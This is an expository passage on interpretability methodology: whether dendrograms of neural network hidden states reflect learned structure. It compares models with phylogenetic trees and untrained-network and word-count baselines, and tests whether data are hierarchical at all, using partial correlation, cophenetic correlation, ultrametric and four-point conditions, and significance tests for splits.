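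They included two controls for amino-acid composition, the proportion of each amino acid in a protein. In ESM2 and ProtT5, which read one protein at a time, distances resembled differences in composition most in the early layers, while the later layers matched the trees best. They also shuffled the amino acids at 80% of the positions within each protein, which leaves its composition unchanged. The match with the trees then dropped significantly for ESM2 and ProtT5, so composition alone can't explain it. For MSA Transformer, the match hardly dropped. Neither control tests whether the similarity of aligned sequences explains the match, since shuffling destroys that similarity along with everything else that depends on order.

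The match was also much better for distant relatives than for close ones. Tule and colleagues compared each protein's five nearest relatives in the tree with its five nearest neighbours in ESM2. In the sets that were easiest to align, at least four of the five matched in only about 22% of cases. A dendrogram could therefore have the wrong lowest branches even when the overall correlation is high.

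In *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) built trees from distances between the models' vectors and compared their branching directly with that of published trees, using the normalised Robinson-Foulds distance. Each internal branch of a tree divides the leaves into two sets, and the distance is the share of these divisions that appear in only one of the two trees. It is 0 if the branching is identical and 1 if the trees share no divisions.

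| Method | TreeBase (1,533 trees) | TreeFam (9,586 trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard alignment and tree software | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Phyla, the authors' own model, trained for this task | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ProGen2-Large | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ESM2 (650 million parameters) | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ESM3 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Evo 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

On TreeBase, Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences differ, gave better trees than any of the existing models. On TreeFam, most of the protein models beat Hamming distance, so they capture something beyond it there, although the paper's introduction presents the TreeBase result as a general failure.

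The poor result for Evo 2 doesn't contradict Goodfire's, because the trees here are of single genes or proteins and Goodfire used whole-genome averages. The paper doesn't contradict Tule and colleagues either, because a correlation over all pairs depends heavily on the large distances between distant relatives, whereas the Robinson-Foulds distance counts a division between close relatives as much as one near the root.

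### Partial correlation

Partial correlation estimates how closely two distances agree after accounting for a third. Suppose we have four invented languages. A and B are sisters, as are C and D, and we know the distances between them in descent, in structure and in a model:

| Pair | Descent | Structure | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C–D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A–C | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| A–D | 8 | 7 | 7 |
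| B–C | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B–D | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Average linkage on the model's distances joins A with B at 3, C with D at 5, and the two pairs at 6.75, which matches the family tree exactly. The model's distances have a correlation of 0.83 with descent and 0.97 with structure. Descent and structure also have a correlation of 0.83 with each other, so the model's correlation with descent may only reflect structure.

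With M for the model, D for descent and S for structure, the partial correlation of M and D given S is:

r(M, D | S) = (r_MD − r_MS × r_DS) / √((1 − r_MS²)(1 − r_DS²))

With unrounded correlations, this gives 0.17 for descent after accounting for structure. Swapping D and S gives 0.91. Structure explains almost all of the model's agreement with the family tree, while descent explains little of its agreement with structure.

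Six pairs are too few to establish this. With real data, a Mantel test can recalculate the partial correlation after each shuffle of the languages. This version can give p-values that are too low if both distances follow the family tree, because shuffling breaks up the family groups.

Measurement error is a bigger problem. Suppose a model's distances equal the true structural distances exactly, and these have a correlation of 0.7 with descent. The researcher's measure of structure has a correlation of only 0.8 with the true distances and, as a result, 0.56 with descent. The partial correlation of the model with descent is then (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.686) = 0.51, even though the model's distances reflect only structure. Controlling for a poorly measured variable leaves much of its effect in place.

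The same problem affects comparisons of plain correlations. In the study of translated speeches, structure was measured from thousands of counts per language, while geography was a single point on a map for each language, and the family tree came from a rough measure of word similarity. Structure may have had the strongest correlation partly because it was measured most precisely.

For proteins, Tule and colleagues already have the tables needed to account for composition. They could test the stronger alternative explanation by adding Hamming distances between aligned sequences.

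### Matched comparisons

A simpler check is to compare pairs that are equal on one measure but differ on the other. In the example, C–D and A–C both have a structural distance of 5, but the descent distance for A–C is twice that for C–D. The model's distance is 5 for both pairs. Among the four pairs with a descent distance of 8, the model's distances range from 5 to 8 and are generally larger when structure differs more. Unlike the formula, these comparisons don't require a linear relation between the measures.

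A few real languages differ in structure from their close relatives. Bjerva and colleagues mention Gagauz, a language spoken mainly in Moldova that is closely related to Turkish but has very different syntax. A model that places Gagauz far from Turkish isn't following descent, but it might be following geography, since the two are spoken in different countries. English is a better test of structure because it is closer to Dutch than to Swedish in both descent and geography, but a comparison of grammar grouped it with Swedish. However, English would be the only untranslated language in the parliamentary speeches, which could make its vector unusual.

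With thousands of bacteria, a researcher can match far more pairs. One set could contain pairs of species with nearly the same frequencies of short base combinations but very different evolutionary distances. If Evo 2's distances still increase with evolutionary distance within this set, those frequencies can't be the reason. For proteins, a researcher could similarly compare pairs that differ at the same share of positions but are different distances apart in the tree, which can happen when some positions have changed more than once.

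## Comparing with untrained networks and simple statistics

If a network can produce a convincing family tree without learning anything about descent, it might even do so without any training. To check, a researcher can build a tree in the same way from an untrained network and compare the two trees.

### Clusters in a random network

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues saw groups in their network's hidden states before training. Kolen studied such groups further by building a network with two hidden units for Reber's grammar and drawing its connections at random from a normal distribution. He then clustered the states for every grammatical string of up to eight letters.

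The tree sorted the strings by their last letter and then by the letter before it. Kolen states that the last two letters of a Reber string determine its node, and this holds for fifteen of the sixteen letter pairs in his tree. For example, TX and SX lead to node 3, and XX leads to node 2. The exception is PV, which appears at both node 4 and node 5, apparently because the P arrow between nodes 3 and 4 runs the other way in his version of the grammar. If the cut is fine enough to separate all the pairs, only the PV cluster can mix nodes, so purity is close to 1 without any training.

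Kolen's conclusion that the clusters don't depend on training, and that the network seems to adjust the output connections that read them, is too strong for the upper branches of the tree. A final T can lead to node 1 or node 2, a final S to node 1 or node 5, and the other three letters are just as ambiguous. A cut into five groups, one for each last letter, therefore mixes two nodes in every group. In Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' trained network, the main branches matched the nodes whatever the last letter was. Comparing the two trees only by purity at a fine cut would miss this difference.

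### Why recent symbols dominate

Kolen explained the clusters by the way each update shrinks the space of possible states. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derive a bound from this. Let f_s(h) be the new state after a network in state h reads the symbol s. Suppose that every symbol brings any two states g and h closer together by at least a fixed factor C:

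|f_s(g) − f_s(h)| ≤ C |g − h|, with C < 1

Now take two strings that end in the same r symbols. Just before those symbols, the network is in state g for one string and h for the other. The first shared symbol leaves the states at most C |g − h| apart, the second at most C² |g − h|, and so on. After all r symbols:

distance ≤ Cʳ |g − h| ≤ Cʳ √N

The last step holds because each of the N hidden units has an activation between 0 and 1, so no two states can be more than √N apart. The longer the shared ending, the closer together the two states must be.

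Small weights make C less than 1. The S-shaped function f in these networks has a slope of at most 1/4, so C is at most a quarter of the largest factor by which the table U can stretch a vector. Tiňo and colleagues used 16 hidden units and starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A random table of this size and range typically stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 2.3, so C is about 0.58. Two strings with the same last ten symbols then end up at most 4 × 0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.02 apart. With more than about 48 units and the same range of weights, this estimate of C exceeds 1 and the bound no longer guarantees that the states contract, although they may still do so in practice.

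### A perfect tree without learning

A network with one hidden unit and fixed weights shows the effect:

h(t) = 0.3 h(t−1) + 0.7 x(t)

The input x is 0 or 1, and the state starts at 0. The last symbol contributes 0.7 if it is a 1, the one before it 0.21, and the first of three 0.063. Average linkage gives this tree for the eight strings of length three, with merge heights in brackets:

```
all strings (0.7)
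    ending in 0 (0.21)
        ending in 00 (0.063)     000 at 0        100 at 0.063
        ending in 10 (0.063)     010 at 0.21     110 at 0.273
    ending in 1 (0.21)
        ending in 01 (0.063)     001 at 0.7      101 at 0.763
        ending in 11 (0.063)     011 at 0.91     111 at 0.973
```

The tree sorts the strings perfectly by their most recent symbols. If we read the strings as binary numbers, the top split separates even from odd, and the next split on the even side separates multiples of four from the other even numbers. Someone who tried those labels could mistakenly report that the network had learned divisibility.

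Labels that depend on the whole string, however, such as whether it has an even or odd number of 1s, match the untrained network's tree no better than chance, because each of the four lowest pairs contains one even string and one odd string. If a trained network's tree did separate even strings from odd ones, this baseline would make that result much more convincing.

The bound guarantees that strings with the same ending are close together, but not that strings with different endings are far apart. If we change the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, reading the same symbol still brings two states closer together. But the state after 110 is now 0.384 and the state after 001 is 0.4, so the first merge joins two strings that differ in every position. Untrained networks can therefore differ in how well their clusters match the strings' endings, so one random network is not enough for a baseline.

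### How much training adds

Tiňo and colleagues tested how well clusters from an untrained network predict the next symbol. They ran a sequence built from four symbols through a random network, divided its hidden states into up to 300 clusters with k-means, and counted how often each symbol followed each cluster. They then used these frequencies, the only learned part of the model, to predict a new sequence.

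They compared this with trained networks and with variable-length Markov models, which predict the next symbol from the last few and use a longer history only where it improves the prediction. One sequence recorded changes in the brightness of a chaotic laser. The other came from a recursive language in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, with 3 replacing 1 and 4 replacing 2, as in 122443. The scores are prediction losses, so lower is better, and giving all four symbols equal probability scores 1.

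| Predictor | Laser | Recursive language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Trained networks' own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Best possible | unknown | 0.477 |

For the laser, the untrained clusters achieved about 97% of the trained networks' improvement over guessing. Recent symbols are enough for most of these predictions, and the untrained states already group inputs by recent symbols. For the recursive language, the untrained clusters achieved about 65% of the improvement, because the network has to remember the whole first half of a string to predict the second half. Training closed 84% of the gap between the untrained clusters and the best possible score.

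Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with both the clusters from untrained networks and the Markov models. For a dendrogram, the equivalent of the Markov model is a tree that groups tokens only by the symbols they share at the end. If the trained network's tree looks the same, it shows no structure in the hidden states beyond those shared symbols.

### Token identity and position in transformers

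A transformer has no running state, so the contraction bound doesn't apply to it. Its hidden states still form groups before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that attention with random weights behaves almost like a plain average over all positions so far. If we leave out normalisation and the feed-forward part (the part of a layer that processes each position separately), the state at position i after one layer is roughly:

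hᵢ ≈ e(wᵢ) + V × [e(w₁) + … + e(wᵢ)] / i

Here e(w) is the input vector of the word w, and V is a fixed random table. Two tokens of "cat" share the term e(cat), so they tend to lie close together even if all the input vectors are random.

The second term, an average over the words up to each position, also creates groups. The averages at positions 50 and 100 of one text share 50 words. If the input vectors are unrelated, the cosine between them is √(50/100) ≈ 0.71, while for averages from two different texts it is about 0. Tokens from the same text can therefore form a branch in an untrained model. If each text has its own topic, the branch will look like a topic the model has learned.

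Position matters because the context term at position i is an average of i unrelated vectors, so its length is proportional to 1/√i. It is ten times as long at position 1 as at position 100, which sets the first few tokens apart. Li and colleagues confirmed this decline in a random attention layer with 32 positions. Models such as GPT-2 and BERT also add a position vector to each input, so tokens at the same position share another term.

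Plate's warning about averages also applies here. Averaging all tokens of a word gives e(w) plus V times the average of the words that come before it, so words that appear in similar texts get similar averages.

Feed-forward layers also make the states of different sequences more similar, even without training. Li and colleagues passed random inputs through untrained 12-layer models and measured the cosine between the final states of different sequences. It averaged 0.46 for the full model, 0.25 with only feed-forward layers, and almost 0 with only attention. The cause is the activation function, which lets positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. With ReLU, the simplest such function, no output is negative, so output vectors tend to point in similar directions, and the expected cosine between two of them is 1/π ≈ 0.32. Further random layers increase it. A high average cosine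 therefore isn't evidence of training, and it's another reason to centre the states of both the trained and untrained models before comparing their trees.

Random weights can also push tokens apart. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) shows that in a simplified random transformer, two tokens can end up pointing in opposite directions. The proof covers only two tokens, but simulations suggest the same happens with more. A tree of such states would have two very clear top branches.

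### Random-weight baselines since 2025

Few studies build a tree from an untrained transformer's hidden states, or even cluster them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* does cluster them, and in its easy condition, clusters from untrained transformers did almost as well as clusters from trained ones. Most recent baselines test other ways of finding structure in hidden states, but those methods carry the same risk of finding structure that training didn't produce.

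*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which represent each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens activate it. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the accuracy of these judgements were often similar for trained and randomised versions, though the gap was larger in the smallest models.

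The researchers also gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that two occurrences of "cat" had nothing in common at the input. The scores then fell to about chance, so token identity probably explains much of the randomised models' success. The randomised models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained models the features covered more tokens in later layers. A researcher can check a tree in a similar way by counting the different words in each branch.

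This result is relevant to clusters that people or language models name after the fact, such as Dalvi and colleagues' BERT clusters. Groups of similar words from an untrained BERT might be almost as easy to name.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 copies that have random weights. When the task was to predict whether a film review is positive, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but the results at every layer were statistically indistinguishable from those for the random copies. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only the middle layers gave results that could be distinguished from those for the random copies.

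The third test used a version of Pythia to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained input embeddings, which by themselves explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so they add some geographical information, but much of it was already in the input embeddings.

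Other methods do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the individual dimensions of hidden states for meaningful features. None of the 175 candidates reached its threshold in untrained versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in untrained Mistral. The untrained models still scored 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings. *Perturbation* (2026), which measures transfer between test items, found no consistent pattern across seven untrained copies of RoBERTa when the items shared no tokens. That test could miss a pattern that differed from copy to copy.

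A method with a strict threshold can return nothing when applied to an untrained network. Agglomerative clustering has no threshold and always returns a tree, so comparing its results with those from an untrained network is more important.

Another check is to follow the clusters through training. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) trained a transformer on several tasks and grouped its hidden states with k-means at different stages. The groups matched the tasks more closely as training went on, even past the point where it would normally have stopped. The architecture and the kind of input stay the same during training, so they can explain any match at the start but not the increase.

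### Which weights to randomise

A baseline can keep more or less of the trained model, and each version tests something different.

| Baseline | What can still create groups | What a better match in the trained model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | token identity, position, surrounding words | training added something |
| Random layers with trained input embeddings | also the word similarities in the embeddings | the layers learned something beyond the embeddings |
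| Trained input embeddings alone | word similarities without context | the layers add something, though perhaps only by mixing in context |
| Word counts | statistics of the text, with no network | the model holds more than these statistics |

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) describes a way to build the second baseline. The method replaces only the weights inside the transformer's layers, using random numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the usual value for initialising these models. The input embeddings and the final normalisation keep their trained values.

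Heap and colleagues instead gave each random weight matrix the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced. By several of their measures, the resulting models resembled the trained models more than models with the original starting weights did. A researcher who compares only against the starting weights may therefore attribute to training an effect that comes from the size of the weights. The trained model may also remain correlated with its own starting weights, a link that fresh random weights avoid. Li and colleagues found weak but detectable correlations between models trained on about 10 billion tokens and their starting versions, and none between models with different starts.

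The two trees must use the same tokens, preparation, linkage and cutting rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a p-value for comparing the trained model with B random copies:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of untrained copies and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained model. The lowest possible p is 0.5 with one copy, 0.05 with 19, and about 0.0099 with 100. Suppose a trained model's tree has an ARI of 0.42 and 100 untrained copies average 0.30, with three of them at 0.42 or above. Then p is 4/101 ≈ 0.04, and the estimated effect of training is 0.12.

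### Word counts as a baseline

A tree of word counts involves no network at all. The researcher counts how often two words occur near each other and compares this with what their separate frequencies would give. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use this measure:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which i and j occur together. If chance predicts that a pair will have a frequency of 0.0001 and its actual frequency in the text is 0.0003, M is 1. If the words occur together as often as chance predicts, M is 0. The main eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, give every word a vector. These vectors are close to the ones word2vec learns, and a researcher can cluster them in the same way as any others.

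Such counts can contain a taxonomy, because the average of M falls roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet. An invented table for four words shows what follows:

| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| fish | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| flower | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| tree | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue, 1.9, belongs to a direction that all four words share. The next, 1.1, belongs to (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants. The last two are both 0.5, and their directions separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The squared distance between two words is 2 − 2M, so bird and fish are 1 apart, and bird and flower are 1.26 apart. Average linkage merges the two animals and the two plants at 1, then joins the pairs at 1.26. The counts alone give the correct taxonomy, and the words vary more along the direction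 that separates animals from plants than along those that separate the words within each pair.

Nava and Wyart proved this order for larger trees and tested it on thousands of 15-word WordNet trees. They compared the main directions of the real vectors with those the theory predicts. Both the count-based vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score possible next words, matched the theory much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words.

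Beating shuffled words doesn't show that Gemma's vectors contain only word counts. The paper describes extending the theory to the training of transformers as a remaining challenge. The study used output vectors, which are fixed for each word, and left out ambiguous words, so it provides little evidence about how hidden states separate the two senses of "bank".

For a tree of tokens, a fairer count-based baseline would include context. It could represent each token by its own word's vector plus the average vector of its neighbours, or of only the preceding neighbours for a decoder such as Llama. If this baseline separates the river and lender senses of "bank" as well as the model does, the split is weak evidence of anything more complex than word association.

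### Whether inherited structure counts as knowledge

Researchers disagree about what to credit to a trained model when its tree matches a taxonomy but a tree built from word counts does too.

The tree may describe the text, as Thornton argued about Elman's. Kolen went further, arguing that clusters of recurrent states give no useful insight into how a network performs its task, because they appear even when there is no task. Nava and Wyart make a related argument about language models. Park and colleagues had proposed that a model represents "bird" as "animal" plus a perpendicular component, so that it can change the kind of animal without affecting whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they calculated from a curve fitted to co-occurrence data, without using a language model. The right angles may be useful to a model, but their presence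 doesn't show that they developed because they are useful.

The opposing view is that a language model learns from text, so much of what it could know is the text's statistics. If a model's vectors place owls near other birds, the model has learned something that a random model lacks, even if a table of counts contains it too. Tiňo and colleagues call even the untrained clusters meaningful, because they are good contexts for prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns against concluding that a layer lacks information because it does no better than the random copies. The BERT layers that do no better still contain information about parts of speech, much of it from the input.

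Asking where the statistics are stored resolves part of the disagreement. In an untrained version of Elman's network, they are in the sentences that the researcher runs through it and averages over, and not in the weights. Gemma's output vectors are part of its weights and contain the statistics, so a researcher can recover the taxonomy from them without giving the model any text. It seems reasonable to count only Gemma's case as knowledge, in a modest sense.

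A simple test separates the two cases in a recurrent network. The researcher gives it each word alone, always from the same starting state h₀:

h = f(W x(w) + U h₀)

The context term is now identical for all words, so if "boy" is nearer to "girl" than to "eat", the difference must come from W. With random weights and one input unit per word, all words are roughly equally far apart. If the trained network still separates nouns from verbs, it has stored the categories in W. For a transformer, the equivalent test is to run each word alone after a start marker. The test can also miss categories the network has learned, because the network may recognise nouns only from the words around them.

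## Testing whether the states are hierarchical at all

Comparing the tree with one from an untrained network can show that training changed the tree, but not that the hidden states form a hierarchy. Agglomerative clustering returns a tree for any data, so a dendrogram doesn't mean the data contain nested groups, as *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) points out. Three small data sets with no hierarchy show how misleading the tree can be.

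### Random noise

Suppose 100 hidden states have 1,000 dimensions each, and every value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two states in each dimension has variance 2, so their squared distance averages 2,000 and their distance is about √2,000 ≈ 44.7. Most of the randomness averages out over 1,000 dimensions, so the distances have a standard deviation of only about 1.

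The tree still has 99 merges, like any other tree with 100 leaves. With average linkage, the merge heights range from roughly 41 to 46. Starting the height axis at 0 puts all the branching in about the top ninth of the drawing, which is a useful warning sign. Starting it at 40 hides that warning and makes the same tree look richly structured.

Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. The effective number is:

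D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here the λ's are the variances along the principal components. In normally distributed data, the standard deviation of the distances is about 1/√(2D) of their average, or 2.2% for D = 1,000. In the earlier example, with 767 dimensions that have a standard deviation of 1 and one that has a standard deviation of 50, D is only 1.7. Distances in such data vary so much that even noise can produce a tree with low merges and long branches, which removes the warning sign.

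### Two crossed features

The earlier rectangle of "boy", "boys", "cat" and "cats" has two crossed features, which means that each value of one occurs with each value of the other. Suppose its corners are:

- boy (0, 0) and boys (0, 1)
- cat (2, 0) and cats (2, 1)

Average linkage joins "boy" with "boys" and "cat" with "cats" at height 1, then joins the two pairs at 2.12, so the top split separates humans from animals.

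If we multiply the second number by 3, "boy" joins "cat" and "boys" joins "cats" at height 2, and the two pairs meet at 3.30, so the top split now separates singular from plural. Standardising the original states turns the rectangle into a square. Its four sides are equal, so which feature ends up at the top depends on the order of the data or a little noise.

A real hierarchy can give the same tree as the original rectangle. Suppose the human words differ in sex, the animal words differ in size, and the two differences lie in separate dimensions:

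- boy (0, 0.5, 0) and girl (0, −0.5, 0)
- lion (2, 0, 0.5) and mouse (2, 0, −0.5)

The two words in each pair are 1 apart, and every human word is √4.5 ≈ 2.12 from every animal word. The merges are at heights 1, 1 and 2.12, so the two dendrograms agree to two decimal places.

The cosine between difference vectors does distinguish the two cases. It is 1 in the crossed example, where boys − boy and cats − cat are the same vector, and 0 in the nested example, where boy − girl and lion − mouse are perpendicular. A researcher can calculate this cosine for the splits inside neighbouring branches. If it is close to 1, or to −1 when the branches list their halves in opposite order, the tree is probably repeating one feature on several branches.

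### Twelve months on a ring

Now place the 12 months at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring months are 0.52 apart, and opposite months are 2 apart. If average linkage breaks ties in calendar order, the tree is:

```
all months (1.59)
    January to April (0.98)
        January, February (0.52)      March, April (0.52)
    May to August (0.98)
        May, June (0.52)              July, August (0.52)
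    September to December (0.98)
        September, October (0.52)     November, December (0.52)
```

The boundaries between the three groups are arbitrary, so the groups are not evidence of seasons. December is as close to January as February is, yet the tree joins December and January only at 1.59. Groups of four starting in February, March or April would fit equally well, and a tiny shift in one month's position can change which grouping the program produces. The three groups are also equally far apart, so which two the program joins first is arbitrary.

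Language models arrange some concepts in circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes circular arrangements of weekdays and months in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the weekdays in the same model more closely. In one set of sentences, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, where equal spacing would give 51. The researchers also collected about 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. The hidden states formed seven clusters, with almost nothing on the arcs between them. A tree of these tokens would probably separate the seven days correctly but then group them arbitrarily.

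In the same study, Gupta and colleagues crossed two features by combining 22 clock times with the seven days of the week in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". The direction of greatest variation followed the time, and the circle of weekdays lay in the next two directions, almost perpendicular to the first. A tree of these 154 states might therefore divide them by time of day and repeat the weekdays on each branch, although neither feature contains the other.

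### Cophenetic correlation

The cophenetic correlation is the usual measure of how well a tree fits its data. It compares the original distances between pairs with their cophenetic distances, the heights at which the pairs first join in the tree. A value of 1 means that the two sets of distances have an exact linear relationship with a positive slope.

| Data | Structure | Cophenetic correlation |
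|---|---|---|
| Boy, girl, lion, mouse | nested | 1.00 |
| Boy, boys, cat, cats (2 by 1 rectangle) | crossed | 0.98 |
| The five words on a line from the first example | two groups | 0.91 |
| Months | ring | 0.68 |
| The crossed words after standardising (square) | crossed | 0.50 |

All the trees in this table use average linkage. The rectangle scores higher than the five words, although the words form two clear groups and the rectangle has no hierarchy. The rectangle's long side is 2 and its diagonal is 2.24, and the tree replaces both with 2.12, so the errors are small.

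A fixed threshold such as 0.8 would therefore accept the crossed features. A researcher can learn more by comparing the score with scores from simulated data of the same size and shape, including data with crossed features if the researcher suspects them.

### Conditions on triples and quadruples

For any three items in a dendrogram, the two largest of the three heights at which pairs merge are equal, because either two items merge first and then join the third at a single height, or all three merge at once. Distances that obey this rule for every triple are called ultrametric, and a dendrogram can reproduce only ultrametric distances exactly.

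In *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, Murtagh (2008) used the rule to measure how hierarchical a data set is. He sampled 300 triples of points and counted those forming a triangle whose two largest angles differed by at most 2 degrees. Such a triangle is either equilateral or has two equal long sides and a short one. The table compares normally distributed noise with two clusters whose means were 10 standard deviations apart in every dimension.

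| Dimensions | Noise: short side / equilateral | Noise: total | Two clusters: short side / equilateral | Two clusters: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 / 0 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.23 / 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 / 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0 / 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 / 0.22 | 0.96 |

Noise passes the test more often than real clusters do at every size shown, because nearly equal distances satisfy the rule. In a nearly equilateral triangle, a tolerance of 2 degrees allows two sides to differ by about 2%. The standard deviation of distances between noise points is 1.6% of the average in 2,000 dimensions and 0.5% in 20,000, so most triangles pass.

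Murtagh concludes that very high-dimensional data are inherently hierarchical, though he describes equal distances as a trivial case. That conclusion doesn't help us read a dendrogram, because the tree that fits equal distances joins all the leaves at one height and has no groups. Triangles with a short side are better evidence. Three points drawn at random from two equal clusters have a 75% chance of including points from both, close to the 0.74 in the last row. In 200 dimensions, however, noise has slightly more of these triangles than the clusters do, so their share also needs to be compared with a simulated baseline.

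Another way to deal with nearly equal distances is to measure the violation relative to the spread within each triple:

(largest − middle) / (largest − smallest)

This ratio is 0 for ultrametric distances and averages about 0.5 for high-dimensional noise, no matter how similar the distances are. It averages 0.40 for the ring of months (excluding equilateral triangles), 0.34 for the five words on a line, and only 0.19 for the rectangle. The ratio can therefore identify noise but not crossed features.

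Many real trees are not ultrametric. In an additive tree, the distance between two items is the length of the path between them, and some branches can be longer than others, for example because one species has changed faster than its relatives. Distances in an additive tree obey the four-point condition. Any four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if we add the two within-pair distances for each split, the two largest sums must be equal.

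The sums for the rectangle are 2, 4 and 4.47, so it fails narrowly. January, April, July and October give 2.83, 2.83 and 4, and fail much more clearly. Noise in 1,000 dimensions nearly passes, because all the sums are close to 89. Points on a line always pass, because a line is a tree with no side branches. For example, the evenly spread states 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3 give 2.2, 4.4 and 4.4. Distances can therefore meet the four-point condition even when the states don't form groups.

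### Trees compared with maps

A tree may fit reasonably well even when another model fits better. Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982), in *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, compared additive trees with maps that place each item at a point on a plane. They generated artificial distances from each model, with different amounts of noise, and fitted both models to each set. The model that had generated the data fitted better at every noise level. They also fitted both models to about twenty real data sets and could clearly classify most of them as better suited to one or the other.

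The comparison is fairly even, because a map of n items on a plane and an additive tree with n leaves both have 2n − 3 adjustable lengths or coordinates. For 12 months, each uses 21 numbers to reproduce 66 distances. A dendrogram has only 11 merge heights, so it is at a disadvantage when compared with a map.

Pruzansky and colleagues found two properties of the distances that help show which model is appropriate. The first is the skewness of their distribution. In a balanced tree with 16 leaves, 64 of the 120 pairs meet at the top and only eight at the lowest level, so there are many large distances and a tail of small ones. The second is the share of elongated triangles, which have two long sides and a short one.

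Checking skewness and elongated triangles is no substitute for fitting both a tree and a spatial map, because both properties can wrongly suggest a tree. A map on a plane reproduces the ring of months exactly and a tree can't, yet the distances between months have a skewness of −0.47, and negative skewness suggests a tree. Of the ring's 220 triangles, 156 are elongated, meaning that the middle side is closer in length to the longest side than to the shortest, which also suggests a tree.

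High-dimensional noise can make a tree fit better than a flat map even when there are no nested groups, because the points are all about equally far apart. More than three equally distant points can't fit on a plane, but an additive tree fits them perfectly by connecting every leaf to one central point. A better-fitting tree is therefore evidence of nested groups only if the branches between its forks are clearly longer than noise would produce.

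### Simulated data and tests of each split

A significance test starts with data that contain no groups. *Interpretable Clustering with the Distinguishability Criterion* (2024) describes a simple version for the first split of a tree. It draws 150 numbers from one normal distribution, clusters them with Ward's linkage, and scores how distinguishable the top two groups are. Repeating this 5,000 times shows what scores to expect when the data contain no groups.

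Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, extended this approach to the rest of the tree. Their procedure starts at the top split:

1. Take the items below the split and estimate a single normal distribution from them.
2. Draw many samples of the same size from that distribution, and cluster each one with the same linkage.
3. Calculate the share of samples whose top split is at least as strong as the real one. This share is the p-value.
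4. If the p-value is below the cutoff, test the next splits down. Otherwise, stop on that branch.

The cluster index was the researchers' most sensitive measure of a split's strength. It divides the items' total squared distance from their own group's mean by their total squared distance from the overall mean, so a lower index means tighter groups. The p-value cutoff for a split with Nⱼ items below it, in a tree with N items, is 0.05 × (Nⱼ − 1)/(N − 1). For example, a split of 96 items in a tree of 150 needs p < 0.032. These cutoffs keep the chance of any false split in the tree at 5% or less.

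Kimes and colleagues tried the procedure on gene activity in 300 tumours of three types. Only the top two splits were significant, and they separated the types almost perfectly. In simulations with a single group in 1,000 dimensions, the procedure produced no false splits in any set of 100 trials.

The test can confirm groups that are not nested. In another simulation, four groups lay at the corners of a square with sides 10 standard deviations long, again in 1,000 dimensions. With the cluster index, the procedure correctly found four significant groups in all 100 trials. But the groups differed along two crossed features, so the order of the splits in each tree was arbitrary.

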